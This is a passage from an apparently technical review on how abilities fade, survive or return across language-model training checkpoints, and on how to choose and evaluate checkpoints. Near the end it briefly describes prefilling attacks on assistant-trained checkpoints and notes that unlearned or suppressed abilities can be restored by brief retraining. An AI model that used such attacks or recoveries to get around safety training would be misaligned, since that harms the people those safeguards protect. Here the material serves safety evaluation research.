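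It is uncertain how much this matters for the models people use. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after common kinds of further training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models. The study did not vary the length of pretraining, so it did not test the effect of overtraining. The clearest declines so far have appeared in models with a billion weights or fewer, often trained on far more tokens per weight than the usual rule recommends.

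### Problems solved and then failed

An average score can also hide changes within a single fine-tuning run. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) recorded which problems a model solved at each of eight checkpoints. They use the term "temporal forgetting" for cases where an earlier checkpoint solves a problem that the final model fails.

They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, two with 7 billion weights and one with 1.5 billion, on 4,000 mathematics problems. Each model was trained once with reinforcement learning (RL) and once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model. The tests included OlympiadBench (competition problems), MATH-500 (easier problems) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions). The next table gives the results for the general 7-billion-weight model, in per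 cent. The last column is the share of questions lost divided by the share that the final model got wrong.

| Training and test | Solved by the final model | Solved by any checkpoint | Solved earlier but failed at the end | Share of final errors solved earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, OlympiadBench | 39.7 | 58.7 | 19.0 | 32 |
| RL, MATH-500 | 73.8 | 89.6 | 15.8 | 60 |
| RL, GPQA | 33.8 | 74.7 | 40.9 | 62 |
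| SFT, OlympiadBench | 40.1 | 55.8 | 15.7 | 26 |
| SFT, MATH-500 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 16.8 | 56 |
| SFT, GPQA | 25.3 | 81.4 | 56.1 | 75 |

Li and colleagues state in their summary that earlier checkpoints had solved 6.4 to 56.1 per cent of the final errors, but those figures are shares of all questions. As shares of the errors, the results for the three models on these tests range from 17 to 75 per cent.

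Most of these answers flipped back and forth rather than fading as in-context learning does in small transformers. Many went from wrong to right to wrong again. During RL, the model's answers to 32.3 per cent of the OlympiadBench problems changed from right to wrong at least once, although its accuracy on that test rose from 22.1 to 39.7 per cent.

### Flips that chance would produce

Some answers would flip between right and wrong even if the model's ability never changed. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem at each of eight checkpoints will solve it at least once in 94 per cent of cases. In 64 per cent of all cases, it will solve the problem at an earlier checkpoint but fail at the last one, which counts as temporal forgetting.

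Li and colleagues tried to limit randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. A checkpoint then gives the same answer each time, so any difference between checkpoints' answers comes from changes in the weights. But a tiny change in the weights can reverse a close choice between two tokens early in a long solution and lead to a different answer. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't show how reliably a checkpoint solves a problem.

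Guessing makes this problem worse on GPQA, where each question has four options. A model that guessed independently at all eight checkpoints would have a forgetting score of about 65 per cent, higher than any score the researchers measured on that test. Real checkpoints do not guess independently, so 65 per cent is a rough upper limit, but the GPQA scores are still weak evidence of lost knowledge.

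Harmon and colleagues provide a correction for guessing when a comparison involves only two models. With k options, the expected share of questions that change from right to wrong by luck is

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Li and colleagues also compared 13 publicly available fine-tuned models with the models they started from. One of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, scored 36.9 per cent on GPQA, compared with 35.4 per cent for its starting model. Yet the questions that the starting model answered correctly and DeepScaleR-1.5B got wrong made up 15.7 per cent of the test. The formula gives 0.646 / 3 × 0.631, or 13.6 per cent, leaving only about 2 points unexplained. On OlympiadBench, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the corresponding share was 6.4 per cent.

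A proper control would sample many answers per problem from each checkpoint and test whether success rates differ between checkpoints by more than they vary across repeated samples from one checkpoint. A smaller check would sample eight answers per problem from the final model and count the problems solved at least once. If eight checkpoints sampled once each solved the same number, there would be no forgetting to explain. Li and colleagues report neither check for their forgetting scores. However, they repeated their comparison of the fine-tuned and starting models on OlympiadBench with eight attempts per problem, and the fine-tuned models still failed a substantial share of the problems that their starting models had solved.

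### Spreading attempts over checkpoints

Li and colleagues used the flips to improve accuracy. Their method, temporal sampling, divides a fixed number of attempts among the most recent checkpoints instead of giving them all to the final model. If checkpoint j solves a problem with probability r_j and gets k_j attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − r₁)^k₁ × (1 − r₂)^k₂ × …

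The next table uses two invented problems and eight attempts. The final and earlier checkpoints are equally good on average, but each is better at a different problem.

| Problem | Success rate, final | Success rate, earlier | All eight attempts from the final model | Four from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 34% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 94% | 80% |
| Average | 17.5% | 17.5% | 64% | 80% |

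Spreading the attempts loses 14 points on problem B and gains 46 on problem A. If both checkpoints had the same success rate on each problem, spreading the attempts would gain nothing.

The method was tested on one RL run of Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 attempts per problem.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, sampling answers from eight checkpoints solved over 19 percentage points more problems than sampling from the final model alone. The gain was over 13 points on another competition, the AMC, and over 4 on the 2025 AIME. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes that someone can recognize the right answer. Li and colleagues therefore also took the most common answer, which gave gains of 7 to 8 points.

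This comparison partly controls for chance, because both sides get 64 attempts. A gain of 19 points suggests that the checkpoints differ in which problems they can solve, but the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from one run, and an AIME has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems and 4 points about one. The baseline is also always the final model. Drawing 64 answers from each checkpoint separately would show whether a single earlier checkpoint does as well as the mixture.

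The gain might also arise because the final model's answers have become less varied. When Qi and colleagues extended reinforcement learning beyond four passes through the data, the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell sharply, while the share of right answers among the problems solved kept rising. Their models had become more consistent on problems they could already solve and less likely to find a rare solution to the others. Sampling the final model with more randomness would test this explanation. If it closed the gap, the final model could still produce the missing solutions, but too rarely for them to appear in 64 ordinary attempts.

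## Whether a faded ability can be recovered

When Li and colleagues spread their attempts over eight checkpoints, the extra correct answers came from weights saved earlier in the run, so they show what those earlier checkpoints could do. Researchers have to work with the final model's weights to find out which abilities remain in it.

### Four levels of recovery

An ability that no longer appears on a standard test may still appear with a different prompt. If no prompt works, the model's internal activations may still contain the information behind it. Even without that information, the network may relearn the ability faster than a network that never had it, but if it doesn't, nothing useful remains of the ability.

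| What remains | Test | What the result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The model can still use the ability | Change the prompt and leave the weights alone | That the model will use it on ordinary prompts |
| Its activations still carry the ability | Train a probe on them, edit them, or switch off a few components | That the model uses the information, since the probe or the edit may do the work |
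| Parts that speed up relearning | Retrain briefly and compare with a network that never had the ability | That the ability itself survived, since general skills also speed up learning |
| Nothing useful | Every test above fails | That another prompt, probe or training set would fail too |

A relearning test can overstate how much of an ability survived if it compares the model only with a network that has random weights. For example, a model might regain an ability in 500 steps while a network with random weights needs 10,000. If a network trained on everything except this ability needs only 600 steps, most of the saving comes from general skills.

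Slow relearning is also ambiguous. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that large weights can make a network worse at learning anything new, so a network may relearn slowly even though it still holds useful parts of the old ability.

### What is left of in-context learning

In the small image-label network, the Flip test shows which strategy dominates, and the ICL test shows whether the network can still learn in context. While the two strategies coexist, the Flip score can fall below 50 per cent even though the ICL score is still high, so the network has the ability but mostly doesn't use it. Later the ICL score also falls, and the network no longer shows the ability even when there is no competing answer.

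Part of the circuit for in-context learning remains after the ability fades. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* found in weight-swapping experiments that the second layer hardly changes, and that replacing the first layer with the one from the peak of in-context learning restores the ability. Because that first layer comes from an older checkpoint, the swap shows that the final second layer is still usable, but not that the final network can learn in context.

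Copying the final second layer let a network learn in context quickly, and this experiment is closer to a relearning test. In the toy model, only the vector a shrinks to zero when the ability fades. Since b and c are still at their targets, a can start to lower the loss at once, which may be why the copy helped.

But the researchers trained a new first layer in this experiment. In the final network's own first layer, each token has come to attend to its own position, and that layer might be harder to change than a random one. A direct test would continue training the complete final network on sequences with reassigned labels and compare how quickly it learns with how quickly a fresh network does.

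More training on the original kind of data does not bring in-context learning back. After fading, it stayed absent for the rest of the ordinary run. Late checkpoints from the CIWL-only run also failed to acquire it when trained on the ordinary data, though this is weaker evidence about recovery because those networks had never learned in context. The likely cause of both results is that a network with a fully formed CIWL strategy already answers the training sequences correctly and gains little from another strategy. Training on sequences that CIWL cannot solve might therefore restore the ability quickly.

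These findings may not extend to other cases, such as the one-layer networks in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which have no leftover induction head to reuse.

### Keeping the in-context strategy by resetting embeddings

Anand and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during training. They studied what they call structural in-context learning, in which a model solves a task from the arrangement of a sentence, regardless of any particular word's embedding. This is the ability that rose and fell in MultiBERT when they tested it with random embeddings in the slots.

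To control the data, one study trained a small BERT-style model on an artificial language of nouns and adjectives with a vocabulary of 10,000. Given "dog is happy", the model must produce "happy dog dog" for the query "dog" and "happy happy happy" for the query "happy". It has to work out whether the query is a noun or an adjective, either in context, from the word's position, or from memory. About 10 per cent of the words could be either, which mildly encouraged the model to use position. Without such words, the in-context solution never appeared.

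With standard training, accuracy on random embeddings peaked early and then fell to zero. In most settings, the model still used the context for familiar words. But when a few words made up most of the data, it lost that ability too and failed on rare words, while its overall accuracy stayed high.

In this task, the model stores the memorized word classes in its embeddings, so Anand and colleagues replaced all the embeddings with new random ones every 1,000 steps. Other researchers had developed this method, called active forgetting, to help models adapt to new languages. Each reset erased what the embeddings had stored, so the rest of the network could do well only by using position. Accuracy on unseen random embeddings became nearly perfect, regardless of how unevenly the words were distributed. But in the most uneven setting, the model took almost 60,000 steps to prefer the context for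 common words, and its accuracy dropped sharply after each reset.

The drawback of the resets is that the model can no longer memorize anything in its embeddings. Anand and colleagues then stopped the resets after a set number of steps and let the embeddings train normally. The resulting model used memory for common words and context for rare and unseen ones, which they call dual process learning. When they stopped the resets too early, the in-context strategy survived only in some runs. The L2 penalty that preserved in-context learning in the 2023 image networks did not preserve this form of it.

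These experiments show how to keep an ability, but they do not test whether a model can regain one it has lost. They also do not establish how long a preserved ability lasts once the resets stop.

Anand and colleagues came closer to recovery in an experiment on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They fine-tuned the finished model on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10 per cent of the tokens with random embeddings at each step and restoring the original embeddings after each update. The model became much better at syllogisms with an unfamiliar term, such as "wugs" in "all wugs are birds", and did about as well as before on other syllogisms. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not help.

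GPT-2 may have recovered the ability or learned it for the first time. The researchers did not show that it had the ability earlier in its training, and the fine-tuning directly trained it to handle random tokens. Comparing it with a model that never had the ability would help tell which explanation is right.

### What fine-tuning leaves intact

Researchers have applied the recovery tests most thoroughly to fine-tuned models, although losses during fine-tuning are closer to forgetting than to transient abilities.

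In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained a small transformer to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model that already counted a could get the right answer by counting a and adding 1. After this training, the model did badly at counting a, as if it had lost the skill.

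Three tests showed that a model trained to count the letter a had not lost that ability after being fine-tuned to count b instead. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, switching off 5 to 15 neurons restored the count of a and damaged the count of b. In most settings, a probe could still read the count of a from the activations. Retraining restored the ability to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps if the model had often counted b in pretraining, and within about 3,000 if it rarely had. A comparison model that learned to count b before a needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a mechanism that stays intact.

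The reduction from 4,500 steps to 3,000 is modest, and the wrapper account fit the results less well at higher learning rates. The two fine-tuning rates were 10 to 100 times lower than the average pretraining rate. At the higher one, the probe became less accurate when the model had rarely counted b before.

The relearning test was repeated on language models that write children's stories. These models were fine-tuned to avoid plot twists, then trained to write them again, and compared with a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The next table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for one of three fine-tuning methods.

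| Retraining steps | Model that had learned to avoid twists | Model that had never seen twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 |

Both models start at the same level, so the faster early rise is good evidence that something of the faded ability survived. But nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on only 16 stories. The gap at 30 steps would then be nine stories against five. The loss curves are stronger evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

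Luo and colleagues cite several studies, including Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in which researchers recovered abilities that fine-tuning or deliberate removal had suppressed. The researchers did this by changing the prompt or by reading the model's hidden representations.

Brief retraining can recover an ability when prompting cannot. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, in which developers try to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. One method cut the language model Yi-6B's accuracy on the targeted text from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the learning rate. Fine-tuning once on that text brought it back to about 77 per cent. After many removal requests in a row, some models' performance collapsed on both the targeted text and everything else. Neither adversarial prompts nor five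 worked examples in the prompt recovered their performance, but brief retraining did.

Retraining on the targeted text is an easy test of recovery, because the text contains what the model has to relearn. Xu and colleagues also retrained on unrelated data, which worked more slowly. If the model recovers the targeted text this way, that is stronger evidence of recovery rather than relearning, since unrelated data cannot teach it. Other models stayed damaged after retraining. The researchers found only one case that looked like a permanent loss of the targeted data without wider harm, and they call it "seemingly irreversible".

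A stricter standard compares the model with one retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applied this standard to image classifiers and found that classifiers that had apparently unlearned a class still differed internally from the retrained ones. Passing an accuracy test for forgetting is therefore weak evidence that the class was erased.

### How suppression turns into erasure

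Jain and colleagues found that mechanisms mostly survive fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned for only 10,000 steps. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned for much longer. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The models soon almost stopped producing the three deleted expansions, which had made up half of their output. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the context, the models still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and used it to predict what came next. This ability disappeared only after orders of magnitude more steps.

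The researchers attribute the two losses of ability to different processes. The optimizer they used, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the data keeps pushing a weight in one direction, it moves about η × t in t steps. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel, and the weight moves only about η × √t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a loss caused by steady pressure happen in a third as many steps, and a loss caused by random drift in a ninth as many.

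Luo and colleagues' measurements fit this prediction at three learning rates. The models stopped producing the deleted expansions on the first schedule and lost their understanding of them on the second. When the researchers changed the loss so that it no longer pushed down already rare expansions, the understanding faded at the same time as before, which suggests that pressure to avoid the expansions did not cause the fading. A penalty that held the weights close to their pretrained values could preserve the understanding, while strong weight decay removed it sooner.

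The same order appeared in an eight-layer transformer that learned English and French and then trained only on English. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. When the researchers added French back before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but after that point it relearned French much more slowly. They saw a similar pattern with English and Turkish. When they fine-tuned larger models that write code, they saw it only in some cases.

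A behaviour may be almost intact soon after it disappears and mostly gone much later, so the result of a recovery test can depend on when it is run.

Luo and colleagues did not study transient abilities, but random drift may affect them too. In the image-label network, the lasting strategy still uses the second layer, which probably protects that layer from drift. A circuit that the new strategy does not use would lack this protection.

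### Abilities that exist before they show

A model can also have an ability before its ordinary behaviour shows it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for small blue circles. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and the others never did. On the same checkpoints, the researchers also tried editing the model's activations in the direction of "blue" and asking for a stronger blue than usual. Each method worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

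Neither method worked on checkpoints from before that point, as they probably would have if the edits themselves had supplied the ability. In another test, the researchers took the part of the network that processes the prompt from a finished model that answered ordinary prompts correctly and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this part swapped in, checkpoints could draw small blue circles from about the same training step as with the other methods. So the rest of the network could already draw them by that step, and later training mainly taught the model to connect the prompt to that ability.

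A model can have an ability long before ordinary prompts bring it out. In a model trained on photographs of faces, ordinary prompts failed to produce women with hats throughout 2 million training steps, but editing the model's activations could produce them from about step 500,000. Park and colleagues note that their evidence comes mainly from simple synthetic pictures.

Test scores may misdate both the appearance and the fading of an ability. The ability can form before the score rises, and it may remain after the score falls.

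### Which losses look like suppression

Abilities lost in short, narrow fine-tuning seem mostly to be suppressed rather than erased, and the same seems true of some low scores in language models. Given one worked example, PaLM with 62 billion weights solved most of the Memo Trap questions it had failed, so it already had the ability. But nobody tracked that model's score on the task through training, so the result does not show that every falling score hides an intact ability.

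In the small image-label network, in-context learning is first suppressed and then partly erased. The network stops favoring the context and later can't use it, though half of the circuit remains. Parts of the old circuits also remain in the Markov chain networks and in the transformer that lost modular addition. These parts could speed up relearning, but only a retraining test would show whether they do.

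Structural in-context learning in MultiBERT is the best candidate for an ability that training erased. Anand and colleagues trained a new probe at every checkpoint, so a change in how the model encoded the information should not have hidden it, yet accuracy on random embeddings still fell to chance. But a probe detects only what is in the activations. Retraining a late checkpoint on sentences with random embeddings, and comparing it with a model that never had the ability, would show whether any of the mechanism remains in the weights.

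## How to evaluate and choose checkpoints

Developers can test only the checkpoints they saved, so they need to decide before a run starts which abilities to track and how often to save. Abilities that barely lower the training loss, such as obeying an instruction that contradicts a familiar text, are the most likely to fade unnoticed. Developers should track these, along with any abilities that users will rely on or that would be dangerous.

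### Tests that separate strategies

A test can detect fading only if the old strategy and the new one give different answers. Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers questions from a manual in its prompt. The training data includes one product's manual, which lists a two-year warranty. The table shows four versions of a question about the warranty.

| Prompt | Answer from the manual | Answer from memory | What the score measures |
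|---|---|---|---|
| The real manual | 2 years | 2 years | Whether either strategy works |
| The same manual, edited to say 3 years | 3 years | 2 years | Which strategy controls the answer |
| A manual for an invented product, with a 5-year warranty | 5 years | None | Whether the model can use a manual |
| No manual | None | 2 years | Whether the model has memorized the fact |

The last three rows correspond to the Flip, ICL and IWL tests in the image-label experiments. A model that has stopped reading manuals would still get a perfect score on the first row. The second and third rows should be interpreted together, because a model may still be able to use a manual when it has no competing memory.

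*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* set up a similar conflict with arithmetic. The answers to the worked examples in the prompt are 1, 2, 3, and the next problem is 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that subtracts answers 8. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the two answers instead of grading free text, so a model could not fail just by using the wrong format. They also averaged over four random choices of worked examples. As a control, they evaluated the same training run on ten ordinary datasets, and those scores stayed stable.

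Each ability needs more than one conflict test. In the same experiments, a checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another built on the same principle, although the results agreed more closely in larger models.

A test also needs to be hard enough that the score drops when the ability weakens. If a model scores 100 per cent at ten checkpoints in a row, the ability may have weakened without changing the score. Recording the probability of the right answer, as well as whether the model ranked it highest, makes such a change easier to see.

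### Spacing the checkpoints

Abilities can change quickly early in training, so it makes sense to save checkpoints at steps that double each time. Eleven checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, cover a run of 1,024,000 steps. But the last two are half the run apart, and an ability could rise and fall between them. Doubling up to step 64,000 and then saving every 64,000 steps avoids this gap and gives 22 checkpoints. For a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, they take up 308 gigabytes.

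Scoring every checkpoint usually takes little compute compared with training. Michaelov and Bergen ran all their Pythia tests in just under 42 hours on one GPU, which is about three minutes for each of 768 scores. The scores should include one from the very start of the run as a baseline.

You can miss a change even when checkpoints are closely spaced. On the arithmetic test above, the 32-billion-weight OLMo-3 scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Someone who tested only the first and last of these checkpoints would have missed the drop. The test had 494 questions, so the drop is too large to be sampling noise.

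Developers need extra checkpoints where they suspect a change, for example around a dip in any score, a new mix of training data or a cut in the learning rate. If they saved the optimizer's state along with the weights, they can also fill in gaps later by restarting from an old checkpoint.

### Telling a real decline from noise

If a model's true accuracy is 60 per cent and the test has 200 questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. Chance alone can easily produce scores between 53 and 67 per cent.

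Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and each is scored on 200 questions with independent errors. The highest of the 20 scores would be on average about 1.87 standard errors, or 6.5 points, above the true value. A plot would then show a peak near 66.5 per cent and a decline, although the model's ability had not changed. With 2,000 questions, the excess would be about 2 points.

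In practice, all checkpoints answer the same questions, and a question that is too hard for one is usually too hard for its neighbours. This makes the false peak smaller but does not remove it. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect in 75 fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They used half of the test questions to pick the most accurate checkpoint, then compared it with the last checkpoint. The picked checkpoint was 1.33 points better on that half but only 0.05 points better on the other half, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

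Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a set of questions tends to bias that score upward, so the reported score should come from a fresh set. Reusing the fresh set for later choices would bias its scores too.

When two checkpoints have answered the same questions, a paired comparison gets more information from the results than an unpaired one. In a hypothetical example, the earlier checkpoint solves 128 of 200 questions and the later one solves 114, a drop of 7 percentage points.

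| | Later checkpoint right | Later checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint right | 108 | 20 |
| Earlier checkpoint wrong | 6 | 66 |

The scores differ by 7 points. Treating them as two separate samples gives a standard error of about 4.9 for the difference, which could therefore easily be noise. But the checkpoints disagree on only 26 questions, and those split 20 to 6. If the checkpoints were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the researchers chose the two checkpoints before seeing the scores. If they chose the earlier one because it had the highest score, they need to repeat the comparison on fresh questions.

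A paired comparison shows that one set of weights is worse than another, but researchers need several runs with different random seeds to learn whether models trained with the same recipe tend to lose the ability. Trott describes work on PolyPythia, a family of models that read the same text in the same order but started from different weights. Their predictions first became alike, then drifted apart and finally grew similar again, most clearly in the larger models. If researchers test a single run while the models differ most, they may learn little about the others.

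Averaging the score curves of several seeds can hide a sharp fall if it happens at a different step in each run. A safer method is to find each run's peak with half of the questions, measure the fall from that peak with the other half, and then average the falls.

Testing many abilities creates a similar problem, because a few will seem to decline by chance. Michaelov and Bergen corrected for this across their statistical tests. The trend on Repetitive Algebra had a t-statistic of −2.1, which would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold if it were the only test, but its p-value after the correction was 0.071.

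### Choosing by validation loss

The way to choose a checkpoint with the least work is to take the one with the lowest validation loss, the loss on held-out data similar to the training data, because this requires no generated answers or specially written tests.

Validation loss is a good guide to average performance when the models being compared differ widely. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different methods for stretching a limited supply of text. Their results on later tasks, plotted against validation loss, all fell on a single curve. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that lower loss went with better average accuracy, but judged single benchmark scores too noisy to rank similar methods.

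*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuning runs that shared a model, a dataset and a recipe. The rank correlation between validation loss and judged quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 means that lower loss always went with higher quality.

Loss is less reliable for choosing among checkpoints from one run. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models pretrained on EEG recordings of brain activity, then fine-tuned for other tasks. Between the 29th and the 49th pass through the data, one model's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05 to 57.07 per cent. Another model's accuracy fell by about two points, and it got worse on 16 of 23 tasks. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave results 0.76 points worse than keeping the last one.

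The training settings that give the lowest validation loss may not give the best model after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a billion-weight OLMo-2 model trained with different weight decay. The version with a weight decay of 0.1 had the lowest validation loss, 2.609. Versions with 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but were noticeably better at reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. For language models of chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) recommends regularly testing candidate checkpoints on a small validation set from the task they will be used for.

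Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss works worst for transient abilities, because by that checkpoint the ability has usually weakened or disappeared.

### Stopping when an ability declines

Another option is to measure the ability itself on held-out questions and keep the checkpoint with the best score. *Don't stop me now* (2026) tested several criteria on small classification datasets and found that choosing by the target measure was generally effective. In the mathematics runs of Chang and colleagues, choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points. It beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.35 points.

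Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to just over 300 raised accuracy on independent questions by only 0.32 points. The fine-tuning runs lasted at most 756 steps, so they provide little evidence about long runs in which an ability collapses. Choosing an earlier checkpoint could help much more in those runs.

Chang and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They found the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints, then kept the checkpoint that gave those answers most often. This worked about as well as choosing by accuracy. But it could fail badly for a transient ability, because if most of the saved checkpoints come from after the decline, the most common answer will be the one the model gives without the ability.

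Early stopping, which ends the run when the score declines, uses less computing power than saving checkpoints and choosing among them afterwards, but it is riskier. Suppose an ability is improving by 1 point per checkpoint, and each score has an independent standard error of 3.5 points. The difference between two successive scores then has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the second score will be lower than the first about 42 per cent of the time. A rule that stops at the first decline would often end the run while the ability was still improving.

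The usual way to avoid stopping training because of a noisy drop in score is a patience rule, which ends training only after a set number of checks without a new best score. But a real decline can also reverse, as in epoch-wise double descent. OLMo-3's score on the arithmetic test recovered from 0 per cent within 20 billion tokens.

Other abilities may still be improving when the one being tracked starts to fade. Singh and colleagues suggested stopping some runs while the training loss is still falling, but said developers would have to judge this case by case. In their image-label networks, stopping early preserves in-context learning but gives up further memorization. Stopping early sacrifices less in a diffusion model, because the period of training after it starts to produce good images and before it starts to copy its training images grows with the size of the training set.

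### Combining checkpoints or changing the run

Developers can average the weights of several checkpoints instead of choosing one, and the resulting model is no slower to run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested this on OLMo-3 by merging five successive checkpoints from a period when scores were swinging, which reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. The researchers also showed that a single further training step hardly changed the model's answers, even at a high learning rate. The swings therefore did not come from step-to-step noise, which averaging would cancel. Averaging is also unlikely to recover an ability that has faded from all the averaged checkpoints.

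Temporal sampling preserves the differences between checkpoints by spreading a model's attempts at a problem over several of them. On the 2024 AIME competition, Li and colleagues reached a pass rate of 22.5 per cent with 5 attempts, while the final model alone needed 64. The method requires storing and loading several models. Li and colleagues reduced this overhead by fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so each checkpoint adds only that small set.

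The remaining option is to change the training to keep the ability from fading. Weight penalties did this for in-context learning in the 2023 image networks, though the networks then memorized little. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, researchers changed the data instead. They continued pretraining an intermediate OLMo-3 checkpoint on text from parts of the original run during which the arithmetic score had improved. The score then stayed high, while on randomly chosen text it kept rising and falling. Text from parts of the run that had favored copying the pattern held the score down. The experiment was small and used one test, and the researchers call it preliminary.

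Biderman and colleagues argue for intervening during training. They cite a finding that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of what it will finally memorize than smaller, fully trained models are. A developer who sees a model starting to memorize sensitive text could therefore change the data before training ends.

| Method | Extra cost | Recent evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
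| Lowest validation loss | One pass over held-out data per checkpoint | 0.76 points worse than the last checkpoint (Chang and colleagues) | Loss can fall while an ability fades |
| Best score on a held-out ability | Test questions and answers for every checkpoint | Better than validation loss, no clear gain over the last checkpoint (Chang and colleagues) | The best score is partly luck |
| Averaging weights | Storing several checkpoints | Smaller swings in OLMo-3 | Cannot be relied on after the ability has gone |
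| Sampling from several checkpoints | Storing and running several models | Gains of 4 to 19 points on competition problems (Li and colleagues) | Someone must recognize the right answer |
| Changing data or regularization | A new or continued training run | Steadier score on one OLMo-3 test | Other abilities may suffer |

The choice of checkpoint matters most when further training follows. The OLMo-3 checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens beat the one at 4.9 trillion on the conflict tests, and it stayed ahead after both had the same training on mathematics. It scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA's science questions, compared with 29.8 per cent for the later checkpoint. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so this gap alone is not conclusive.

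The researchers also gave both checkpoints general assistant training and tested them with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53 per cent for robustness, compared with 21 per cent for the later one, and also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint. The result comes from a single pretraining run, so it does not show how often such a gap occurs.

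### Safety tests on a single snapshot

A safety test on one checkpoint can mislead because a dangerous ability may appear only after the test, be temporarily weak at that checkpoint, or be suppressed in a way that a new prompt or brief retraining would undo. If the arithmetic test had measured a dangerous skill, an evaluator who tested OLMo-3 at 2.19 trillion tokens would have reported that the model lacked it.

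The effect of fine-tuning also varies from one checkpoint to the next. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* fine-tuned a series of OLMo-3 checkpoints on code with security holes, a kind of training that can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The same training made some checkpoints measurably more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. Testing one checkpoint is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is safe to fine-tune.

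For dangerous abilities, it makes sense to use the highest score from any checkpoint. Selecting the highest score tends to overstate the ability, but this errs on the side of caution. For protective behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, the lowest score is the cautious choice. A developer should also protect its saved checkpoints as carefully as the released model, since an early one may have a dangerous ability that the final one lacks.

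### What regulators and developers require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers of models that could cause large-scale harm. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects such developers to test their models. The code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules behind the code took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

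Developers that sign the code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at certain trigger points. They choose these points themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development, and must describe and justify them in a written framework. They must also do a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

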